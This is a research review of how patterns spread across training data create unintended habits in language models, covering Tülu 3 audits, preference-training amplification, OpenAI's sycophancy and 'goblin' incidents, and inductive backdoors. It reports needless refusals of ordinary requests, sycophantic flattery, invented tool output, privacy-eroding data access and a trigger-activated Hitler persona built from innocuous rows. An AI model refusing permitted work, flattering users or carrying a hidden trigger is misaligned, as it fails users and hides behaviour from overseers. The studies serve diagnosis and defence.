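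The individual failures are easier to interpret. GPT-5.1 replied to a list of plans for different weather ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") with a Python program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function called "purchaseVoucher", apparently because of the financial vocabulary, and warned that the request was probably illegal. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

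These failures don't depend on one exact wording. The team took 45 top prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 responses. Outside mathematics, failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. Ye and colleagues cite the work as evidence that surprising side effects of training occur in deployed models. That reading is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can confirm what causes the failures in the commercial models.

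Some learned cues may have no simple description. Haiku 4.5 always denied that 2+5=7 when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Writing the 2 as 2.0 made no difference, but writing the 5 as 5.0 nearly eliminated the denials. Among other small sums, the model tended to accept those where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wordings. An auditor who looks only for cues that are easy to name, such as "formal wording", would probably miss this one.

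### Tracing a failure back to the data

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from a failure and looks for the training rows that led to it. It needs access to the training data, so the team used it on Tülu 3, whose data is public.

To prepare the dataset, a language model writes ten attributes for each prompt and ten for each response, which gives about 9.4 million of each for Tülu 3. TURF embeds them all and groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, averaging about 376 attributes each. The team first tried embedding whole prompts, but that made it hard to separate subject matter from style.

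Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model responds with a long explanation full of code. An LLM judge lists ten attributes of that response without being given the rubric, because a judge given the rubric tends to restate it with attributes such as "didn't follow instructions". A second judge is then given the rubric and picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure, such as code examples.

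For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It looks up the prompts those responses answered and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs among them. The likely trigger is whichever attribute of the user's prompt belongs to the cluster with the highest count. In the mergesort example, the cluster for mentioning a programming concept scored 847 out of 1,000, and the cluster for writing in Korean scored 3.

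The count doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the whole dataset. If 80 per cent of prompts were in English, "written in English" would score about 800 for almost any behaviour. A feature that occurs in only a few hundred rows can't score highly, even if it always accompanies the failure. A TURF result is therefore best treated as a lead to check by looking at the data and, if possible, by retraining.

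### Cues in Tülu 3's data

SURF found that Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the dataset, 85 per cent of them in one coding chunk, Evol CodeAlpaca. In that chunk of 107,276 prompts, the word appears roughly 16 times per thousand prompts, compared with 0.4 per thousand in the rest of the mix. In this training data, the word is therefore good evidence that code will follow.

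A much smaller part of the training data teaches Tülu 3 who made it. Murray and colleagues counted 220 such prompts among 940,000, yet the trained model sometimes also credits the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with other companies' models. TURF gave "The query asks about the creator of an AI model" a count of 212. Although this is well below 831, such prompts make up only about 0.02 per cent of the dataset, so they were roughly 900 times as common among the retrieved rows as in the whole dataset.

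A filter may have made this worse. *Tulu 3* reports that the developers removed responses containing information about models or their developers, along with rows containing keywords such as "OpenAI". This makes the model less likely to say that it is ChatGPT, but it would also have removed rows showing that other companies make language models. If so, a per-example filter helped create an aggregate flaw by deleting the counterexamples. Murray and colleagues did not test this, though it would be easy to test.

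Tülu 3 refuses ordinary questions about the iPhone 13. A simple text search traced this to several training examples in which the assistant refuses to give technical details of that phone. The examples were presumably meant to teach the model to refuse requests for confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions that name the phone.

Two other cues affect benchmark scores. NuminaMath, a mathematics chunk, makes up 6.8 per cent of the SFT mix. LaTeX appears in 23 per cent of its prompts but only 0.07 per cent of those in the other mathematics chunks. Given the sizes of the chunks, about 99 per cent of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX come from NuminaMath. Of NuminaMath's responses, 65 per cent use sympy, a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to sympy when deployed, so it sometimes invents the module's output.

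To test whether LaTeX was the trigger, the team took problems from another mathematics dataset and added LaTeX formatting without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50 per cent. Its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the LaTeX formatting made the problems harder for the model.

The other cue is the layout of tasks that involve extracting information from a passage. These rows contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", along with instructions to give answers such as "YES" or "NO". The team put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into the same layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 per cent shorter on average and were often a single word with no working, and its performance dropped by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B, from another developer, showed only minor changes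 in length and accuracy, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

### Changing the data to test the cause

A match between a cue in the data and a habit in the model doesn't prove that one caused the other. Murray and colleagues tested the link for the false denials of real inventions by retraining.

Tülu 3's training mix includes CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model when not to go along with a user. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and each response correctly denies the claim. A model could therefore fit these rows perfectly by denying every claim of this form, even the true ones.

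The team varied the number of these rebuttals in the training data, and the number of added rows that paired a question about a real invention with an answer. Removing rebuttals and adding rows about real inventions each made the models less likely to deny true claims. Every model still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims, so neither change did much to weaken the behaviour the developers wanted.

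The rest of CoCoNot contributed too. When the team left it out, the models' background rate of denying true claims went down. Rows where the response rejects a user's premise on different subjects had apparently made the models more likely to contradict people in general. An auditor who examined only the 250 invention questions would have found the main cause but missed this one.

The developers' tests did not reveal the interaction. *Tulu 3* describes the safety data, which includes CoCoNot, as generally "orthogonal" to the rest. Removing the safety data cut the average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other scores roughly unchanged. This is compatible with the retraining results, because a benchmark average can easily stay the same even if the model starts to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

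The developers found that contrastive prompts, which resemble requests the model should refuse but are safe to answer, helped prevent needless refusals, and they named CoCoNot as a source of such prompts. So the same chunk marked a boundary for refusals but not for questions about inventions.

### Sentence patterns as cues

A cue can be as abstract as the order of parts of speech. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences such as adverb, verb, name, verb. They call a template spuriously predictive in a subject area if it is significantly more frequent there than in the whole dataset. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which share a template.

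For a controlled test, the team made 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, with a separate template for each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. The team fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, at three sizes and then asked for facts using either the template from training or one from a different subject area. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 94 per cent of the time with the template from training and 40 per cent of the time with the other. The smaller models' accuracy dropped similarly, from 93 to 42 per cent and from 92 to 51 per cent.

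Meaning had surprisingly little influence on the models' answers. When key words in the template were replaced with their opposites, the original answer should no longer have fit, but the models still gave it at least 90 per cent of the time, about as often as with synonyms. Random words lowered this rate sharply, to 24 per cent or less, so the answers still depended partly on the words.

The design makes the effect look stronger than it might be in ordinary data. To avoid giving hints, the team wrote every template as a neutral statement that two things are related, so the template and the subject were the only signs of which fact to supply. The experiment shows how readily models pick up such a cue, but not how often they would follow it instead of a clear question.

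Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in FLAN v2, a collection of older language tasks that makes up almost 10 per cent of Tülu 3's SFT mix. On its sentiment questions, OLMo 2 scored 85 per cent with synonyms of familiar templates and 48 per cent with synonyms of unfamiliar ones. But the team had no record of which templates the model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as familiar if the model got the original version right. A model that fails the original will probably fail a close paraphrase too, whatever the reason. Part of the gap therefore comes from how they sorted the questions, which makes this result weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

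### Later training, larger models and longer prompts

The Tülu 3 cases concern SFT data, but the finished model was also trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Because Ai2 released the model from each stage, Murray and colleagues could follow a few cues across the stages. They measured how much more often a behaviour occurred when a prompt contained the cue.

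One cue was the language of the prompt. When asked in English how many planets there are, Tülu 3 names all eight and mentions Pluto, but in Malay it just gives the number. Another cue was the phrase "Write a Python function", which makes the model skip its usual introduction and go straight to the code. Later training strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the team could not find a rule that predicted which. The habits generally persisted. The model still invented sympy results after reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though this habit lowers accuracy and the training rewards correct answers.

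This evidence is preliminary because the team followed only a handful of cues and did not repeat the reinforcement learning when they retrained models on altered data. Changing the SFT data probably has an effect in the same direction after the later stages, but its final size is hard to predict.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same SFT data. The smallest followed the three cues in this test most consistently, but the two larger models also clearly responded to them.

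Text before the user's question made more difference. Claude models failed much less often, though they still failed sometimes, when given the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. This could be because those prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail. But in a separate test of Tülu 3, putting almost any earlier exchange before a question about a real invention reduced false denials, even when that exchange contained rebuttals. The training rows were short questions with nothing before them, and that may have been part of the cue.

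All the study's searches used a single prompt and a single response, which limits what the study can show about ordinary use. Longer conversations may dilute these habits, or they may contain cues of their own that a single-turn search can't find.

### Whether the training method matters

SFT trains a model only on good responses, while preference training also uses worse ones, so models trained in these two ways might differ in how easily they pick up a cue. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*.

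They planted irrelevant patterns in either 10 or 90 per cent of the training data. Some were features that only the correct responses had, such as an unnecessary date. Others narrowed the range of examples, for instance by making every correct answer to a mathematics problem fall between 1 and 5. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of nine patterns, two levels, three methods and three sizes of Llama. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, at each of the two levels.

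| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain a particular word | 55 → 57 | 78 → 78 | 80 → 81 |
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54 → 64 | 79 → 78 | 80 → 75 |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 40 → 42 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 32 |
| Questions on a document: answers come only from the last 70% of the text | 44 → 32 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 29 |
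| Questions on a document: the preferred response is always "no answer" | 47 → 11 | 31 → 28 | 31 → 20 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are more robust in mathematics, that SFT is stronger on documents, and that no method is best everywhere. But most of the gaps between methods already appear at 10 per cent. Since the team trained no models on clean data, those gaps may only reflect how well each method teaches the task.

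The change between the two levels is more informative. DPO's average accuracy changed by no more than about 3 points on any of the nine patterns, while SFT's fell by 12 points on one and 36 on another. Nine in ten of the responses that SFT trained on were "no answer", which explains the 36-point drop.

DPO may have seemed to protect against spurious cues only because it changed the models less. The SFT models went through their data three times, while the DPO models went through theirs once, at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) nearly seven times lower. Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a model has learned a cue, because a response can include a pointless date and still be correct.

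## What preference comparisons reward without anyone intending it

A rater compares two answers about how to descale a kettle. Both are correct, but one uses numbered steps and the other is a short paragraph. The rater picks the steps, though either choice would be reasonable. A preference dataset contains thousands of such choices, and a model trained on it learns whatever features are more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. If numbered steps usually win, the model learns to write them, even for people who wanted a sentence.

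Preference data is especially prone to aggregate flaws. A per-example filter can catch a mistake in an SFT row, but when both responses in a preference pair are acceptable, neither choice is a mistake, so there is no error to catch. Most datasets also don't record why the rater chose one response over the other. A response that won because it was accurate may also have been longer or friendlier, and the label counts equally in favor of all these features.

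### From choices to rewards

Developers usually turn choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score, called its reward. The probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here r(x, y) is the reward of response y, the symbol ≻ means "beats", and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so if both responses in every pair end with a question, the comparisons can't show whether raters like closing questions.

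In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to estimate r from the choices. They then train the language model to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model it started as, and E is the average over prompts and the responses that π gives. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. This objective has a known solution,

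π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from this solution. Rearranging it expresses the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

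L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))].

y_w is the winning response, y_l is the losing one, and E is now the average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss falls when the model raises the winner's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises the loser's.

### How a slight tendency becomes a habit

An idealised example shows how preference comparisons can affect a cue such as numbered lists. Suppose the starting model uses them in 20 per cent of its answers and generates both responses in each pair. When only one response has a list, raters choose it 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that this rate is the same for every such pair and that lists are unrelated to anything else raters care about.

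The implied reward for a list is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the solution above multiplies the odds of using a list by (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This raises the odds from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to about 14.4, so the trained model uses lists in about 93 per cent of its answers.

SFT on the chosen responses would increase the use of lists far less. Under the same assumptions, 23 per cent of the chosen responses and 17 per cent of the rejected ones have a list, so a model that matched the chosen responses' frequency would go only from 20 to 23 per cent. An auditor who counts lists in the chosen responses, as one would in an SFT set, will see almost nothing unusual. A more useful check is to count how often the response with a list is chosen when the other has none.

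The result is sensitive to both the win rate and β. The final share would be 36 per cent if lists won 52 per cent of the time, or if they won 60 per cent of the time but β were 0.5.

Preference training is meant to produce some amplification. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about it but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Preference training can turn a majority preference into consistent behaviour, and it works the same way whether the majority favours accurate answers or answers formatted as lists.

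The idealisation leaves out several factors. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, and in experiments by Shuieh and colleagues, planted cues had little effect on DPO. Models also have limited capacity, and an answer with a list may win because such answers tend to be more complete. Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Most pairs get only one verdict, so a sufficiently flexible model could fit each verdict as if it were certain instead of learning a 60 per cent tendency.

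The assumption that every pair has the same win rate also matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that when optimisation is weak and the reward model fits the raters' choices, whether training makes a feature more or less common depends on the feature's average log-odds of winning in mixed pairs, where only one response has it. Suppose a feature wins 60 per cent of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs and 1 per cent of the time in the rest. It wins 54 per cent of the time overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so training would at first make it rarer. A few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones, and the overall win rate would not reveal this.

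### Length, lists and jargon

Length was one of the first such cues researchers studied. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024), cited in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025), found that response length correlates with the labels in preference datasets. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on people's preferences gave first responses 71 characters longer than models without that fine-tuning. The gap was 297 characters over a whole conversation, but some of this may be because people talk longer to models they like.

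Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a dataset with the reward models trained on it. They took 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which several leading open reward models use. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. In the idealised example, a cue that starts in 20 per cent of answers would rise to 99 per cent at the first rate and 59 per cent at the second.

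To find out what the reward models had learned, the team needed pairs of responses that differed in one feature and little else. They had a language model rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been through the same process. They did this for 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. The five features were length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

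The reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, and the models favoured both much more than people did. For lists, they disagreed on only about 15 per cent. People also strongly preferred the list between otherwise similar versions, so the reward models had learned a real human preference. Responses with jargon had a slight lead in the training data, but it was misleading. The lead may have come from other qualities of those responses, since people did not share the models' preference when jargon was the main difference.

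The team then added training pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, while their scores on a general test hardly changed. This is good evidence that the mix of pairs can control these preferences, though it doesn't prove that the original mix caused them. The same method slightly reduced agreement with people on lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not overvalued to begin with.

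### Agreeing with the user

Raters may prefer a response that agrees with the user because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Balancing the topics in a dataset doesn't remove this bias. Suppose half the users favour a policy and half oppose it, and raters tend to choose the response that agrees with the user. The chosen responses may be evenly split on the policy, but training on them still teaches the model to agree with whoever is asking.

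Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by saying they think the answer is X but aren't sure. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

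They then sampled several responses from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more samples made the selected response more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This supports their account of amplification, but they didn't examine the human choices behind these reward models. Their case that raters' biases shape the rewards therefore depends on the mathematics and on earlier studies.

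Replacing human raters with language models may make the problem worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models, used as judges, chose the more sycophantic response about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

### Refusals, and preferences nobody thought to look for

All of these studies began with a list of suspected biases. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that doesn't need one:

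1. Embed both responses in each pair and subtract one embedding from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active in an average pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and have it describe the difference in words. Keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
4. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

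The first three steps don't use the raters' choices, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to rate the responses. They show which preferences a dataset can measure. For instance, responses in PRISM, a dataset that sampled from 21 language models, differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment, where one model was prompted to write four answers with diverse values, differ more in topic and content.

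Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results. The third column gives the change in a response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
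| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts, users' strongest preference was against refusals. The team confirmed that in pairs with high values of this feature, one response tended to correctly refuse a toxic request while the other gave an unsafe answer. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for making models helpful and harmless, raters preferred the refusals. Developers often combine such datasets, and the opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

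A reward model trained on the LMArena data picked the safe response on only 8.9 per cent of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss on other skills. The experiment didn't include training a chatbot with the corrected reward.

The examples suggest that annotators rejected responses that mentioned sustainability because it had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Each choice was sensible, but a model trained on these choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

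The method finds correlations, so a feature may appear to be preferred because of something that accompanies it. It also misses part of what drives the choices. On average, its features achieved 67 per cent of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

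*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment of why an update made its model sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These ratings judge single responses rather than compare them, but they have the same weakness as comparisons, because a user can reasonably approve of one supportive reply without wanting a model that always agrees.

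OpenAI's checks before release could not easily catch the update's sycophancy. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

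In the second, more comical incident, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A single goblin metaphor is harmless, but they became even more common in later models.

An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. This is the mixed-pair comparison from the idealised example, applied to a reward signal instead of human choices.

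Although OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The model's outputs then went into later SFT data, where OpenAI found many rows that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage mentions of goblins. Filtering by word also needs care, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

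### Whether raters' opinions come along

A model that can pick up raters' taste in formatting might also pick up their views on subjects that never come up in the data. Researchers at Stanford tested this by training four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, with DPO. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs rated by people in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The conversations came from the part of PRISM where participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversies.

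The four models then answered questions from international opinion surveys, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people in each country. They found no reliable sign that a model's answers were closer to opinion in its own raters' country. All four models' answers were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, probably because of what the original model learned in pretraining.

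The two models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. But only 3 of the 22 features measured differed reliably, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. A classifier correctly identified which model had produced an output 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing given how much its accuracy varied.

This is weak evidence that opinions don't transfer in general. The model was tiny, and 600 pairs may be too few to shift its opinions on anything. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) did find that who the raters were affected how models behaved, but on the behaviour being rated. Models trained on women's ratings of toxicity produced slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's, and showed no significant change in emotional awareness. Together, the two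 studies suggest that an auditor should check whether groups of raters disagree about the qualities they are judging before considering their views on other topics.

### When a shared preference is a flaw

Raters who favor lists may simply want them, in which case a model that provides lists is serving them well. One way to check is to rewrite responses so that they differ in little besides the feature being tested. In experiments that did this, raters still preferred lists but no longer preferred jargon. A preference that passes this test can still cause problems when a model applies it everywhere.

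One reason is that raters differ. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in Community Alignment disagreed about lists more than about any other feature. Most preferred them, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this division. If 60 per cent of raters always want lists and 40 per cent never do, the pooled choices look the same as if everyone preferred lists 60 per cent of the time. In the idealised example, both datasets produce a model that uses lists in 93 per cent of its answers. This would suit raters who all prefer lists 60 per cent of the time tolerably well, but would badly serve the 40 per cent who never want them in the divided group. Separating the choices by rater would reveal the difference, but only if the dataset records who made each choice and has enough choices from each person.

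In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the 2025 update, OpenAI similarly concluded that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised more ways for users to adjust the model. That is a reasonable answer for tone and formatting but a poor one for flattery, since someone who chooses an agreeable model may still be harmed by its agreement.

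Raters also judge one response at a time, so they never rate how often a model should do something. A person may enjoy a goblin in each of ten separate comparisons but be tired of goblins by the third one in a single conversation. To learn whether people want the habit, a developer has to show them many responses from the trained model or let them use it for a while.

Refusals on LMArena are a different case, because the users probably did want the answers they chose. Reversing their labels replaces their judgement with the developer's. There are good reasons to do this when a request is dangerous, but the developer should describe it as a decision about what the model is for, not as correcting a labelling error.

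## Facts, personas and norms that examples imply only together

Suppose a training row gives the distance from an unnamed city to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The city could lie anywhere on a circle around Sydney. A second row with its distance to Lima narrows the possibilities to the two points where the circles around Sydney and Lima cross, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. Each row is an ordinary fact about geography, but together they identify the city as Paris.

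In joint implication, each row is true or harmless by itself, and the conclusion follows only from many rows together. For example, if each row gives the distance from an unnamed city to a known one, a reader with a map could combine them to work out that the unnamed city is Paris. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a trait passes between models through data whose content is unrelated to the trait.

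### Learning a fact that no row states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that models can make such inferences. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 rows, about 5,000 per city, that asked for the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no row revealed a coded city's location by naming a place near it. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures memorised in pretraining.

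No training row contained a question about what a coded city was. When the team asked after training, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. They also gave the correct local food a 57 per cent probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries. These results were clearly above the baseline, which was how often the models gave the same answers to questions about the other coded cities.

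Another task used coin flips, where a single row gives almost no evidence of the coin's bias. A head is only 1.14 times as likely from a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time as from a 70 per cent coin, and telling the two apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating the bias outright, but the team could use the models' probabilities to identify which coin each had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

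Treutlein and colleagues worried that a developer might censor training data by deleting every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave enough scattered evidence for a model to reconstruct it. They thought this unlikely with the models of 2024, which failed on many of the harder tasks, such as learning more complicated mathematical functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and current models are far stronger than either.

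They also tried putting up to 200 relevant rows in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model essentially failed the city and coin tasks. It couldn't reason in writing before answering, so the result is little evidence of how well a modern model could audit the same rows. But it does suggest that a model's immediate answers after reading a sample of rows poorly predict what training on them will do.

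### Bird names and a biography

Training examples can also imply together who is speaking. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird. The answers were 208 American bird names from an 1838 book, all now out of use. One outdated name might come from an old field guide, but a speaker who uses only outdated names probably lived in the nineteenth century. The trained model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona and would say, for example, that the United States has 38 states.

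In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and found a much weaker effect. In their version, every request that received an outdated name came from a user called Michael. After training on those rows alone, at most 10 per cent of the models' answers to Michael's general questions showed the persona.

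The team then added rows in which other users made the same requests and received names that are still in use. The persona appeared in 72 per cent of Qwen's answers to Michael and 77 per cent of Gemma's, but remained rare in answers to other users. Clarke and colleagues found that their LLM judge was lenient, so the size of the rise is more reliable than the exact rates.

An auditor who trained a small model on the outdated names alone would have found little wrong, and the added rows were even more harmless. The models learned the persona from the contrast between the two, which exists only in the combined dataset.

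Betley and colleagues also built a dataset of personal details that are individually innocuous but together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Models trained on it said they were Hitler and expressed extreme views. Ninety such examples were enough to produce this persona, even when mixed with 3,000 ordinary responses. In that mixture, the persona appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so ordinary chats wouldn't have revealed it.

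That model may have learned something less than a persona. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the mixed dataset. With the trigger present, the model often claimed to be Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" The training seems to have made "Hitler" a likely answer to almost any question about who someone is. It did not cause a general loss of ability, since a version trained on the biography rows scored 95 per cent on a standard set of arithmetic problems, against 94 per cent for the original model.

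### Helpful conversations that weaken respect for privacy

A set of examples can also imply a norm. Suppose that in one training example, an assistant looks through a user's emails to book a flight, and the user is glad it did. That example is unobjectionable on its own. But if thousands of examples are like it, and the assistant never asks permission, a model may learn that it is allowed to use any information it can access.

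Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy Collapse* with 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each paired with two equally useful responses. The assistant asked permission before consulting emails, files or logs in one response, and used whatever was relevant without asking in the other. They fine-tuned copies of the same models on one version or the other, then tested each copy on 493 scenarios that measure how well a model distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate information sharing.

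Models trained on the assistant that asked permission lost less than 1.5 per cent of their accuracy. Those trained on the assistant that didn't ask lost 70 per cent on average, and GPT-4o mini lost 98 per cent. Because the requests and the usefulness of the responses were matched, the difference most likely comes from how the assistant handled access to information.

The team also fine-tuned two models on existing datasets, using 3,000 examples from each conversational dataset. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost on the privacy scenarios, as a percentage of their original accuracy.

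| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | 33.3 | 22.1 |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| Code with added debugging output | 20.2 | 18.8 |

These losses are relative, so a model that began with 90 per cent accuracy and lost 24.3 per cent of it would end at 68 per cent. As a control, the team trained models on 3,000 school arithmetic problems, which reduced accuracy by only 1.7 per cent. That rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause. But arithmetic problems differ from empathetic conversations in almost every way, so we can't learn from the control which quality of the conversations causes the loss. The paired office responses are better evidence of that.

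A developer could easily miss the loss. After training on the empathetic or customer support conversations, the models' scores on a benchmark of harmful requests changed by at most 2 per cent, and their general knowledge held steady or improved. Putting up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt, without any training, had no significant effect on privacy.

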